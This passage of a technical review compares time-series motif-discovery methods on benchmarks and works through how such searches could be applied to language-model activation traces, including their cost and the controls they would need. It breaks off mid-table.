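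In a later test, Feremans and colleagues removed the difference in dimensions by using the five fixed-length datasets with a single dimension, plus a mixture of four of them. They gave every method the true motif length, made the series longer and added noise between the motifs.

| Method | Average F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotiSet | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| LoCoMotif | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
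| MotiPlus | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Motiflets | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| MMotifs | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GrammarViz | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

MotiSet, from the same paper as MotiPlus, searches for the best combination of motif sets instead of adding one set at a time. The top three methods scored too closely to rank on six datasets, and LoCoMotif and MotiSet each came first on three. LoCoMotif's large lead on the full benchmark therefore probably comes partly from using several dimensions. GrammarViz fell in the ranking because Feremans and colleagues counted extra motif sets as errors. They argue that it returns far more sets than the other methods, which gives it an unfair advantage when extra sets are not penalised.

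### Results on annotated recordings

Guerrini and colleagues tested 11 methods on 569 series from eight datasets, including heartbeats, arm movements and the gestures of surgeons operating a robot. Most are continuous recordings, but the researchers joined separate pieces to make the arm-movement dataset and a sign-language dataset. Six of the datasets can be used to compare the main methods. The two spread columns give the standard deviation of lengths as a percentage of the average motif length, first among occurrences of one motif and then between different motifs. The other columns give average F1.

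| Dataset | Spread within motifs | Spread between motifs | STOMP | VALMOD | Pan-matrix profile | LoCoMotif | SetFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm movements | 4% | 17% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Heartbeats, mixed types | 13% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Heartbeats, normal only | 4% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Pulse during running | 5% | 0% | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
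| Surgery, master controls | 24% | 42% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Surgery, robot arms | 24% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

SetFinder and STOMP, which search for motifs of a single length, have the highest average scores of the five methods. LoCoMotif did best on the surgical gestures, where lengths vary most, but even there it scored only 0.33. No method was best on every dataset. On the arm movements, for instance, MDL-Clust, which groups windows when doing so shortens the description of the series, scored 0.66.

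The pan-matrix profile's low scores on the surgical data may come from how Guerrini and colleagues ranked its motifs. They say they chose the closest pairs "regardless of window size", whereas their version of VALMOD divides distances by √ℓ. If they ranked by raw distance, which favours short windows, many of the top motifs would have been less than half as long as the true gestures.

The remaining two datasets are on household appliances and sign language, and motifs cover only 8 and 10 percent of their series. The best F1 was 0.16 on the appliance data and 0.20 on the sign language data. VALMOD, the pan-matrix profile and LoCoMotif produced no results on either dataset because they crashed or exceeded the 20,000-second time limit.

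### How much help each method received

LoCoMotif's drop from first place on TSMD-Bench to a low average here has at least two likely causes. The first is normalization. LoCoMotif normalizes the whole series but not each window, and Guerrini and colleagues report that it mistook flat stretches of their synthetic series for motifs. The joined series in the 2023 paper contain instances that were already normalized one by one, with no flat gaps between them. The second is tuning, which differed considerably between the studies:

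| Study | Length given to one-length methods | Range given to other methods | Further settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues (2024) | True length, or the mean if lengths vary | True length only, or 10th to 90th percentile if lengths vary | Tuned on 50 labelled series per dataset |
| Feremans and colleagues | True length | True length only | Tuned on 50 labelled series per dataset |
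| Guerrini and colleagues | Average true length | Shortest to longest true length | Number of motifs and SetFinder's radius from the labels, several others at default |

In their 2024 benchmark, Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues tried nine values of ρ for LoCoMotif, each with and without warping, whereas Guerrini and colleagues don't list ρ among the settings they adjusted. GrammarViz ranked among the best four methods when Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues tuned its window, word length and alphabet on labelled series, but it scored 0.00 on normal heartbeats when Guerrini and colleagues set only its window and the number of motifs.

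All three studies therefore measure how well a method performs with help from the labels. An analyst with an unlabelled trace would probably get worse results from any of these methods.

### Does searching many lengths beat one tuned length?

On the real recordings, searching a range of lengths did not generally beat using a single well-chosen length. STOMP, which uses a single length, beat VALMOD and the pan-matrix profile on three of the six datasets, with wide margins on the mixed heartbeats. It was slightly behind VALMOD on the other three. It did well even on the surgical data, where different gestures have very different lengths.

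A range of lengths becomes useful when the motifs' lengths are further apart. Guerrini and colleagues varied the lengths of the two motifs from 40 to 500 points in the synthetic series mentioned earlier, and only VALMOD still performed well at the extremes. The scoring rule partly explains why STOMP's accuracy dropped there. With equal numbers of 40-point and 500-point occurrences, the average length is 270 points. A 270-point window can match a 500-point occurrence, but a 40-point occurrence fills only 15 percent of the window, too little for a match. In general, a window of average length can match both only if the longer occurrence is less than three times the length of the shorter.

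The ranking changed when Guerrini and colleagues stretched and shortened the occurrences of the same motif. STOMP, the pan-matrix profile and Motiflets lost accuracy even at small variations, as did LoCoMotif, although it was designed for this case. PEPA was the most robust. It groups similar short windows and then merges neighbouring ones into longer occurrences. SetFinder was less accurate than PEPA but also stable, even though it uses a single length.

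None of the studies measures how quickly STOMP's accuracy falls when the analyst guesses the wrong motif length, or compares a few widely spaced window lengths with a full range. The results support using one length when the analyst roughly knows the motif length, and a range when the motifs may differ in length by a factor of three or more.

### What extra knowledge of length added

More precise information about length did not improve LoCoMotif. In *Steering the LoCoMotif*, Yurtman, Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues (2025) added constraints to the method and tested them one at a time on the same kind of joined series. LoCoMotif already had a general range of lengths, and F1 tended to get worse when they also required every occurrence to fall within the true range for its own motif set. Making that range a preference instead of a requirement did not improve F1 either.

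They suggest that warping is responsible, because it produces occurrences of varying length and the constraint then rejects some of them. LoCoMotif builds its paths without accounting for the constraint. PROM's tolerance may also contribute, since lengthening an occurrence from 60 percent of its true length to the full length doesn't raise the score.

Other information helped more. Restricting where motifs could start and end raised F1 to 1 in most cases, though these restrictions nearly specify the answer. Limiting the number of occurrences and naming one region that had to contain a motif also helped. In the physiotherapy recordings, combining separate length ranges, an expected count of ten and known resting positions gave better results than using the resting positions alone, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

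The resting positions mattered because patients repeated each exercise many times in a row. Without them, LoCoMotif often found windows that began in the middle of one repetition and ended in the middle of the next. These windows have the right length and recur just as reliably, but one that is off by half a cycle has an overlap rate of only one third.

### What the tests can tell about activations

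None of these studies tested the methods on activations, so any conclusion about networks is an inference. The results most likely to transfer are those about the methods' weaknesses. If a computation recurs only a few times in a long trace, the low scores on appliances and sign language are a better guide than the results on TSMD-Bench, where motifs fill half of each series. Methods with a fixed window lost accuracy on the synthetic series, and they should also lose accuracy on activations if the same steps take more tokens in one place than in another.

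LoCoMotif succeeds on data with several dimensions, but the benchmark's largest dataset has only 24, far fewer than a whole activation vector can have. If two vectors of 4,096 dimensions differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each dimension, their squared distance is about 41, and the published formula gives them a similarity of about 10⁻¹⁸ even though they match closely. An analyst would need to reduce the vectors' dimensionality first or rescale the distance.

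Researchers could build a similar labelled test for activations by writing prompts that repeat known tasks with unrelated ones in between, running the model on the whole text and labelling the tokens of each task. This would be better than cutting out stretches of activations and joining them, because a language model's activations depend on all the preceding text, so the model would never produce the joined sequence. The labels would show where a task recurs, but the model might not carry it out with the same internal computation each time.

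## Do recurring computations in networks differ in length?

Searching many lengths is worth the extra computation only if the patterns in a network's activity last for different numbers of tokens. They probably do, but nobody appears to have measured this directly. No published study seems to have run VALMOD, a pan-matrix profile or even an ordinary matrix profile on activations. The evidence comes from older recurrent networks, features with different timescales, and research on reasoning models, where researchers usually choose the unit of analysis before looking at the activations.

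### Phrases of different lengths in recurrent networks

The closest precedent for motif search in activations is *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a tool for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a vector of hidden values at each word. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the hidden units that stay above the threshold for the whole phrase. It then ranks other stretches of text by how many of the same units stay above the threshold throughout. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase. Because the tool compares sets of units instead of values at each position, a match can be shorter or longer than the selected phrase.

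In a network trained on nested parentheses, selecting a phrase at the fourth level of nesting returned other fourth-level phrases of various lengths. In a network trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, with various lengths and different first words. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when the progression was longer or shorter than usual.

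These examples suggest that occurrences of the same pattern can differ in length, which even a pan-matrix profile doesn't cover. However, the matching rule accounts for some of the variation. A unit that stays on for five words also stays on for any three of them, so every long match contains shorter ones that share at least as many units. The tool has to break ties between them using the number of additional active units and the length of the stretch. Requiring the units to be off on both sides of the match makes the boundaries more meaningful.

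A matrix profile could also miss these patterns because LSTMVis matches units that stay high, whereas a z-normalized search ignores the level of activation and excludes constant windows. The search would detect only the points where a unit switches on and off, and a window would need to fit the phrase's length to include both.

Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis, so they checked the noun-phrase result outside it. They compared the on-off patterns of all labelled phrases and found that noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups.

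Researchers have since extracted recurring population states, patterns of activity across many units, from both simple recurrent networks and large language models. If the positions of a concept are labelled, averaging the activity over them gives a candidate state. Without labels, a program has to group similar states. The extracted states corresponded to concrete or abstract concepts in the text, and artificially inducing a state changed how the network generated the associated concept. This is stronger evidence than a visual match, but a state describes activity at one moment, so finding it again doesn't reveal how many tokens the surrounding computation takes. To get lengths, an analyst could give each state a symbol and search the resulting string for repeats, much as the grammar-based methods do.

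### Features with different timescales

Luo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that activity in a language model unfolds at several speeds. Their sparse autoencoder keeps a running state for each feature and learns a coefficient λ, between 0 and 0.999, that determines how much of the state carries over from one token to the next. If each firing's influence is multiplied by λ at every token, it halves in about 7 tokens at λ = 0.9, in 69 at λ = 0.99 and in 693 at the upper limit. Training favours a large λ for features that help to reconstruct later activations.

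No one sets these timescales by hand, so they are better evidence than units chosen in advance. But a timescale is not the same as a motif length, because a feature for a document's topic can remain useful for thousands of tokens without any pattern repeating, and a feature that matters for only one token can be part of a long, regular sequence.

### Steps cut from the text

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and researchers usually divide it into steps based on the text. *TRACES* (2026) lists the main options as single tokens or sentences, paragraphs, and special markers that the model is prompted to write. Paragraphs appear to be the most common choice.

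In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompt models to start each reasoning step with "Step X:" and keep it on a single line. At each layer, they measure the similarity between every pair of tokens within a step. They then add up how much these similarities change from one layer to the next to get the step's "reasoning energy". The method accepts steps with any number of tokens, and they group the steps into seven clusters that recur across problems. The final cluster had the lowest energy in mathematical reasoning by Phi-4-mini, but often had the highest in two other models on other tasks.

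This approach can compare steps of 15 and 60 tokens, which a fixed window can't. But it reduces each step to one number, which hides everything that happens inside the step, and it splits any computation that crosses a boundary. The clusters are also weaker evidence of recurring computation than they seem, because Wei and colleagues describe each step with numbers extracted from a running sum over all the steps so far, and these numbers can only stay level or grow. The clusters may therefore partly reflect how far the model has got in its answer. The energy could also depend on step length. With few tokens and thousands of dimensions, even unrelated similarity tables tend to look alike, so short steps may score low for statistical reasons alone.

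Paragraph breaks are more natural because the model produces them without being told to. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labels each paragraph with the kinds of mental process it contains, such as deriving a result or organizing information. About 82 percent of paragraphs contained exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 chains of thought, the share was 73 percent for paragraphs and 89 percent for sentences. The sample averaged 111.7 paragraphs and 182.3 sentences per chain, or about 1.6 sentences per paragraph. Assuming 20 to 30 tokens per sentence, the average paragraph would have about 33 to 49 tokens.

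According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), blank lines can also split a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. The paper therefore cuts only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence.

Other researchers divide the text into steps by looking for typical phrases. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests such a rule on 545 answers to science questions. The rule produced an average of 62.1 steps per answer, and 91.5 percent of them matched the steps chosen by another language model. Nearly all the errors were steps that the rule had failed to split. Since the second model also worked from the text, the agreement shows that the rule divides the text well, but not that the network's activity changes at the same points. The rule also merges pieces shorter than 100 characters, or about 25 tokens at four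 characters per token, so a histogram of its step lengths would contain little below that length regardless of the network's activity.

### Measured step lengths

There seems to be no published distribution of natural step lengths in tokens. The nearest thing comes from *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which divides the same chains of thought at natural boundaries but uses a setting *b* to control how far apart the boundaries are. The average step length in six models closely followed this setting:

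| Setting *b* | Average step length, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 128.2 to 129.9 |
| 256 tokens | 255.2 to 256.8 |
| 512 tokens | 499.8 to 513.0 |

These averages describe the setting and don't measure how long the model's computations last. Individual lengths vary around each average because the natural boundaries are unevenly spaced.

Step size can still affect a study's results. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains models to avoid unhelpful steps, each a fixed number of tokens long. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, increasing the step size from 350 to 650 tokens lengthened the average answer from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens and reduced accuracy from 33.9 to 29.0 percent. On an easier test, steps of 150 tokens also gave lower accuracy than steps of 350. The best step size for assigning penalties needn't match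 the length of any computation, but choosing a single window size for analyzing activations will probably affect results in a similar way.

Boundaries can also come from the network's own values. *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* (2026) tries this as an alternative to blank lines, for the purpose of saving memory. Its method places a boundary wherever the attention a token receives differs from that of the previous token by more than twice the median change. This makes no assumption about punctuation, but it will find boundaries in almost any data. If the changes were normally distributed noise, about 18 percent would exceed the limit, giving an average segment of fewer than six tokens. An analyst would have to show that the segment lengths differ from those in noise before using them as evidence.

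### What sampling and smoothing hide

Recording activations at regular intervals requires no decisions about the text, but it can miss short patterns. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) record activations at every tenth token while models solve 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. A five-token pattern contributes at most one recorded state, and often none. A 40-token pattern contributes four, but two occurrences are sampled at the same positions within the pattern only if they start a multiple of ten tokens apart, which is true of one in ten randomly placed pairs. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that fixed sampling may miss finer structure.

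Their main result also depends on correcting for length. They measure how directly the activations move from start to finish by dividing the straight-line distance by the length of the path. Longer paths automatically score lower, just as a random walk four times as long is about half as direct. In reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before they corrected for length and +0.41 afterwards. This reversal is another reason to give every motif length its own baseline.

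(The researchers have published their recordings, about three terabytes in total. A search with windows of 100 tokens or more would have at least ten recorded states per window, so this archive could support a first test for long motifs.)

Recording every token keeps the short patterns, but later processing can remove them. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measure how far the activations move from each token to the next, and warn that too much smoothing can obscure brief events such as backtracking. But to compare answers of different lengths, they rescale each one to a common length. A 50-token event takes up 10 percent of a 500-token answer but 1 percent of a 5,000-token answer, so events of the same length no longer appear equally long. They then average the movement over the whole answer to get a final score, which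 predicts well whether the answer is correct but can't show how long any event lasted.

A trace can also be too noisy to search. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that take activations as input) to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. When a probe was applied to one token at a time, its estimated probability changed by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens. A motif search on such a trace could be slow, as VALMOD's was on noisy muscle recordings. Part of the noise may come from the probe, which was trained on final tokens and then applied to all the others.

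Chrabąszcz and colleagues get a stable trace by keeping the highest value that each internal dimension of the probe has reached so far. This raised the average accuracy score from 72.0 to 92.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the method is poorly suited to finding repeats, because an exact repeat of a pattern can't exceed the maxima set by the first occurrence, so the trace stays flat. A moving average over a few tokens would preserve repeats but blur any pattern shorter than the averaging window.

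### Repeated text, repeated format or repeated computation

Even a motif with a clear length may not be a recurring computation. Most simply, it may come from repeated text. If a model restates the question halfway through its answer, many of the activations will be similar because the tokens are the same. A motif may also come from repeated format, where the layout or stock phrases recur around different content. In a recurring computation, the network performs the same operation on different content, whatever the wording and layout. The three can overlap, since a model that repeats a calculation often uses the same words for it.

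Chains of thought are likely to contain a lot of repeated formatting. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites an analysis of answers to mathematics problems in which about 90 percent of the occurrences of "Wait", and over 92 percent of those of "Alternatively", came directly after a blank line. *ATTNPO* (2026) relies on this regularity to cut chains of thought at words such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore". A blank line followed by a stock word could produce hundreds of short, nearly identical patterns in a trace, and these would probably rank above a longer computation that varies between occurrences. Some of the regularity may come from the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model, so the motifs could differ between models that solve problems in similar ways.

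In an experiment on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an effect of the text could easily be mistaken for an effect of the computation. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, treat the model's activations as time series. They recorded 128 values per token while the model wrote 256 tokens, and calculated an index that combines long-range correlation with changes in synchrony. The index was higher for reasoning prompts than for prompts to repeat a word or phrase, and higher in the intact model than in models with damaged layers.

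The damage was in blocks 20 to 23, but the recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. In a transformer, earlier blocks receive nothing from later ones except through the tokens the model has already written. The damage could therefore have affected the recordings only by changing the text the model wrote. Ugail and Howard recommend recording from the damaged blocks as well. Feeding the same text to both versions of the model would be a useful precaution in motif search.

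(The index also reveals little about motif length. One part summarizes how fluctuations grow across windows of 4 to 32 tokens, and the other looks only at rhythms with periods of about 7 to 20 tokens.)

### Controls that separate the three causes

An analyst who finds a matching pair can change the text of one occurrence, run the model again and check whether the match survives. In the ideal case, three such changes are enough to tell the causes apart:

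| Cause of the match | New wording, same layout and operation | New layout, same wording and operation | New operation, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Repeated format | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Repeated computation | Kept | Kept | Lost |

Suppose a model adds numbers digit by digit, and its trace has similar windows for 47 + 38 and 26 + 36, which both require carrying a one. If a similar window also appears for 41 + 38, which has no carry, the match probably reflects the format. If no similar window appears for 41 + 38, but one does when the original sums are written in words, carrying becomes a better explanation.

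Researchers usually change the wording by paraphrasing prompts. Gjølbye and colleagues cite earlier work that changed the subject matter of an argument while keeping its logic fixed, and found that the curvature of the activations' path reflected the logic. That work followed the path from layer to layer, so it doesn't establish that patterns over many tokens behave the same way. Paraphrasing also changes the number of tokens, so a search for equal-length patterns could miss a computation that the network repeated. A failed match is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst also tries a method that allows stretching.

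Shuffling the tokens tests whether a pattern depends on their order. The analyst has to shuffle the text and run the model again, since rearranging the recorded trace only estimates how often matches occur by chance. If the pattern survives in the shuffled text, it probably depends on individual tokens. If it disappears, the cause could be a computation or ordinary grammar, because shuffled text is unlike the model's usual input. Reordering whole sentences instead keeps most of the grammar intact.

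A check that takes less compute uses the embedding layer, which represents each token before the network adds any context. Furuya and Tanimura leave this layer out of their score because its changes reflect the identity of the tokens, which also makes it a good control. If a motif found in a later layer is just as clear in the embeddings, repeated text is the simplest explanation.

None of these controls changes the activations, so to test whether the matched activity affects the model's answer, the analyst has to change that activity. In the example of the two sums, one could take the trace's values from a sum without a carry, such as 21 + 34, and insert them into the matching window of 47 + 38, leaving the rest of each activation vector alone. If the trace represents the carry, the model should answer 75 instead of 85. Inserting values from another sum with a carry should leave the answer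 unchanged, and inserting the values from 21 + 34 into a window that the search didn't match should have less effect.

Such tests can fail even when the observed pattern is robust. Gjølbye and colleagues changed activations along a direction that predicts a problem's difficulty, but larger changes did not have correspondingly larger effects on the shape of the path. The direction was therefore not a usable control for difficulty.

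Inserting values is also harder when the two occurrences differ in length, because the positions in a 40-token window have no obvious one-to-one match with those in a 60-token window. An analyst could align the windows first, or change only the last few tokens, where the computation's result should be available. If the swap then had the predicted effect in both directions, it would support the claim that one computation can take different numbers of tokens much better than any of the step lengths measured from text do.

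## Cost and coverage on a reasoning trace: a worked calculation

Suppose an analyst records a 20,000-token trace while a reasoning model works on a hard problem, and wants to find repeated patterns of any length from 4 to 400 tokens. This 100-fold range runs from a short phrase to about ten of the short paragraphs that such models write. This section estimates the computation that search would need, using the formulas from earlier sections and published timings for other data. It does not report an experiment.

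### Where the expense lies

At length 4, the trace has 19,997 windows, which form about 2 × 10⁸ pairs. Longer windows form slightly fewer pairs. Searching every length takes 397 self-joins, which cover about 8 × 10¹⁰ pairs in total.

The fastest exact program would need about eight seconds to do this for a single trace, but the work grows with the number of traces. If each activation vector has 4,096 dimensions and the analyst searches every dimension separately, one layer produces 4,096 traces and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Searching every dimension instead of one projection multiplies the work by 4,096, about ten times the increase from searching all 397 lengths instead of one. An analyst with ten well-chosen projections can therefore search every length, and reducing the number of lengths matters mainly to someone with thousands of traces.

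### What a window of the wrong length costs

Suppose a stretch of e tokens occurs twice, the second time as an exact copy, and the analyst searches with longer windows of w tokens. Assume that the surrounding tokens are unrelated and have the same mean and variance as the repeated stretch.

The correlation of two windows is the average product of their paired values after z-normalization. Over the e repeated tokens, each value meets its own copy, so the products average 1. Over the other w − e tokens, they average 0. The expected correlation is therefore about

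ρ ≈ e/w.

A correlation of at least 0.8 requires w to be at most 1.25e. A 100-token motif reaches 0.8 in a 125-token window but only 0.5 in a 200-token window. If the two occurrences match imperfectly, with correlation r, the estimate becomes r × e/w. This is why the correlation for the 40-token pattern in an earlier example fell from 0.99 to 0.94 at 42 tokens.

A window shorter than the motif usually still matches, but it returns only a fragment. A 50-token window matches 51 overlapping fragments of a 100-token motif, and none of them shows where the motif starts or ends.

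The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal variance. If the repeated part's standard deviation is s times that of its surroundings, the expected correlation is es²/(es² + w − e), and the limit for a correlation of 0.8 becomes

w ≤ e(1 + s²/4).

A burst of activity with twice the standard deviation of its surroundings can still be detected with a window up to twice its length. For a quiet pattern with half the standard deviation of its surroundings, the window can be only 6 percent longer than the pattern, so a weak computation next to strong activity is easy to miss.

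The correlation also rises when the repeated part has a much higher level than its surroundings, because both windows then contain the same step. But any two windows with a step in the same place would get this increase, so the higher correlation is weaker evidence of a repeat. If the surroundings also resemble each other, for instance because the text has a fixed layout, the correlation falls more slowly than e/w. This makes the motif easier to find but its ends harder to locate.

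Individual motifs also vary around the expected value. If values are independent, the unrelated tokens add a random term with a standard deviation of about √(w − e)/w, which is 0.04 for a 100-token motif in a 125-token window but 0.2 for a 4-token motif in a 5-token window. Autocorrelation increases this standard deviation. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide for motifs of a few tokens, and it doesn't apply to occurrences of different lengths.

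### Spacing the lengths by a constant factor

The tolerance is a percentage of the motif's length, so it makes sense to space the search lengths by a constant factor instead of a constant step. Starting at 4, multiplying by 1.25, rounding and stopping at 400 gives 22 lengths:

4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 19, 24, 30, 37, 47, 58, 73, 91, 114, 142, 178, 222, 278, 347, 400.

The search compares 4.4 × 10⁹ pairs, one eighteenth of the full number. Any motif length in the range is either on this list or between two neighbouring lengths on it. A window of the longer length contains the whole motif and has an expected correlation of at least 0.8, and a window of the shorter length covers at least 80 percent of the motif. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.9 would require up to 45 lengths, and lowering it to 0.5 would require 8. The 10-, 40- and 160-token windows suggested earlier are spaced even further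 apart. For a 20-token motif, the 40-token window has an expected correlation of only 0.5, and the 10-token window covers half the motif.

At short lengths, however, a correlation of 0.8 can't be distinguished from chance matches. In 20,000 independent random values, the best chance match has a correlation of about 0.88 at 25 tokens and stays above 0.8 until about 35. A 20-token motif that falls to 0.8 in a 25-token window would therefore rank below the best chance match. In a smooth trace, the problem extends to longer windows. A simple remedy is to search every length up to 37 and use the wider spacing only above that. This takes 45 self-joins, about a ninth of the full search.

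Ranade's parameter study gives some evidence that widely spaced lengths can work. Indexing every eighth length instead of every second one cut PANACHE's total running time to 37 percent. In searches over lengths 30 to 80, neighbouring indexed lengths then differed by a factor of up to 1.27. The program still recovered all 740 reference motifs, although some counted as recovered for having a similar distance rather than the correct position. Most of these motifs were nearly exact repeats, so the result may not hold for weaker ones.

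After finding its best matches, the program also searched the neighbouring lengths, and an analyst using the 22 lengths should do the same. Suppose two 91-token windows match within an exact 100-token repeat. Extending both windows token by token keeps the correlation at 1 until they reach the end of the repeat. If they start at the first repeated token, the correlation then falls to about 0.91 at 110 tokens and 0.88 at 114. If they start later, the analyst also has to extend them backwards. Extending a few hundred pairs takes very little time compared with a self-join.

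### The same range with VALMOD, SKIMP and PANACHE

In the best case, VALMOD needs one self-join at length 4 and then 50 distances per window at each of the other 396 lengths, for a total of about 6 × 10⁸ distances, or three self-joins. It needs more when the best match is weaker. If we again assume that the last match on the decisive list has a correlation of 0.8, covering lengths 4 to 400 takes 4 full profiles when the best pair has a correlation of 0.95 at every length, 8 at 0.90 and 24 at 0.85. At 0.82 or below, it takes all 397.

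That assumption is unrealistic for short windows. A z-normalized window of 4 tokens is a point on an ordinary sphere, and the share of random points whose correlation with it exceeds c is (1 − c)/2. A list of the 50 best matches among 20,000 therefore ends at a correlation of about 0.995, which makes the lower bound on distance very small for all unlisted matches. To confirm a pair at length 10 from a profile at length 4, VALMOD would need a correlation above 0.998, but the best chance match at length 10 reaches only about 0.993.

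Standard deviations also change sharply in short windows. If four values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the fifth lies 1 above their mean, the standard deviation rises to 0.41, and all of that window's bounds drop to about a quarter of their previous values. Linardi and colleagues used no motif length below 256 in their timing tests, so they didn't encounter this problem. For this trace, it would be better to run ordinary self-joins up to about 40 tokens and start VALMOD there, which reduces its length ratio to 10.

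SKIMP has the opposite weakness of reaching the short lengths late. It starts at 202, continues with 103 and 302, and reaches 28 at the 8th profile, 16 at the 16th and 10 at the 32nd. The first length below 10 is 7, at the 64th profile. By then it has computed 31 profiles for lengths above 202, where the geometric list has only four. These figures assume that the program rounds midpoints up. Rounding down would give a length of 9 at the 32nd profile.

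An analyst can keep the early overview that SKIMP gives by visiting the 22 lengths in SKIMP's order, starting near 40 instead of 202. However, STUMPY's version of SKIMP accepts only a constant step between lengths, so the analyst would have to run the single-length function separately for each one.

PANACHE has difficulties at both ends of the range. It groups windows by their Fourier coefficients, and its code always allows for at least three coefficients because fewer would not spread the windows over enough groups. But a 4-token window has only one usable coefficient, and a window of 5 or 6 tokens has only two. Many unrelated short windows would therefore share a group, and the program inspects only part of a crowded group.

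At 400 tokens, a window has 199 usable coefficients, of which PANACHE keeps at most 15. These describe waves with periods of about 27 tokens or more. If the trace changes sharply from token to token, the kept coefficients could capture less than a tenth of its variation. PANACHE would then group windows mostly by their slow trends, and its lower bound would reject few candidates. PANACHE should work better on a smooth projection.

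The methods also give different guarantees for this trace:

| Method | Pairs compared | What is exact | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-joins at all 397 lengths | 8 × 10¹⁰ | Nearest neighbour of every window | Nothing at these lengths |
| VALMOD | 6 × 10⁸ at best, about 8 × 10¹⁰ at worst | Closest pair at every length | Nearest neighbours of many other windows |
| SKIMP, stopped after 64 profiles | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | Every entry at 64 lengths | The other 333 lengths |
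| Geometric spacing | 4.4 × 10⁹ | Every entry at 22 lengths | The other 375 lengths |
| PANACHE | Depends on the data | Distance of every reported pair | Closer pairs that it never compared |

### Published timings at this scale

Ranade timed 51 lengths on series of 16,000 and 32,000 points, using a server with 44 virtual processors. SCAMP took 0.73 and 2.04 seconds, and STUMPY took 16.3 and 34.0. Interpolating to 20,000 points gives about 0.02 seconds per length for SCAMP and 0.4 for STUMPY. The running time of both programs is nearly independent of window length, so these rates give a rough estimate for the whole range:

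| Lengths searched | SCAMP, one trace | SCAMP, 4,096 traces | STUMPY, one trace | STUMPY, 4,096 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.4 s | 30 minutes | 9 s | 10 hours |
| 45 | 0.9 s | 1 hour | 18 s | 21 hours |
| 397 | 8 s | 9 hours | 2.7 minutes | 7.6 days |

Real searches with SCAMP and STUMPY would take somewhat longer, because their timings leave out start-up and motif extraction. If PANACHE's running time grows in proportion to the number of lengths, it would need about 4 seconds for all 397, including writing out its results. That is only twice as fast as an exact SCAMP search over all 397 lengths, and ten times slower than SCAMP at the 22 lengths. For a trace of this size, there is little reason to give up exact nearest neighbours for speed.

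STUMPY's documentation gives slower times on older hardware. At a window length of 50, 16 processors took 0.99 seconds for 16,384 points and 2.39 seconds for 32,768. This suggests about 1.3 seconds per window length for our trace, or a little over eight minutes for all 397. With two processors, the full search would take about 17 minutes.

Graphics processors don't help with a single trace this short. In the same documentation, one graphics card took 3.69 seconds for 16,384 points, about twice as long as two ordinary processors. A machine with sixteen graphics cards took 35 seconds, and almost as long for 256 points, so nearly all of that time must be fixed overhead. In Ranade's timings on newer hardware, SCAMP was slower on an H100 than on the server's ordinary processors at 32,000 points, and slightly faster at 64,000. Searching many traces at once might make better use of a graphics card,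 but neither source includes a test of this.

### Exclusion zones

No common rule for the exclusion zone works well over the whole range from 4 to 400. The next table shows how many tokens two windows can share and still count as separate:

| Exclusion zone | 4-token windows | 40-token windows | 400-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 1 | 19 | 199 |
| A quarter of the length | 2 | 29 | 299 |
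| Fixed at 8 tokens | 0 | 32 | 392 |

STUMPY's default exclusion zone is a quarter of the window length, and Ranade's tests used the fixed zone. With 4-token windows, a proportional zone allows matches between windows that start only two or three tokens apart. If the trace is smooth over ten tokens, these matches show only that it is smooth. The fixed zone prevents most of them but is far too narrow for long windows.

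One solution is to require the two windows in a pair to start at least ℓ tokens apart, so that they never share a token, or as far apart as the trace's autocorrelation extends if that is longer. A minimum separation of 400 tokens removes only about 4 percent of all pairs. It also prevents a long window from matching a repeat that starts less than 400 tokens later, so the search would have to find closely spaced repeats at shorter lengths.

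### Windows that cross a prompt boundary

So far the trace has come from one problem. If it instead consists of 40 separate problems of 500 tokens each, joined end to end, it contains 39 boundaries. Each one affects ℓ − 1 windows:

| Window length | Windows that cross a boundary |
|---|---|
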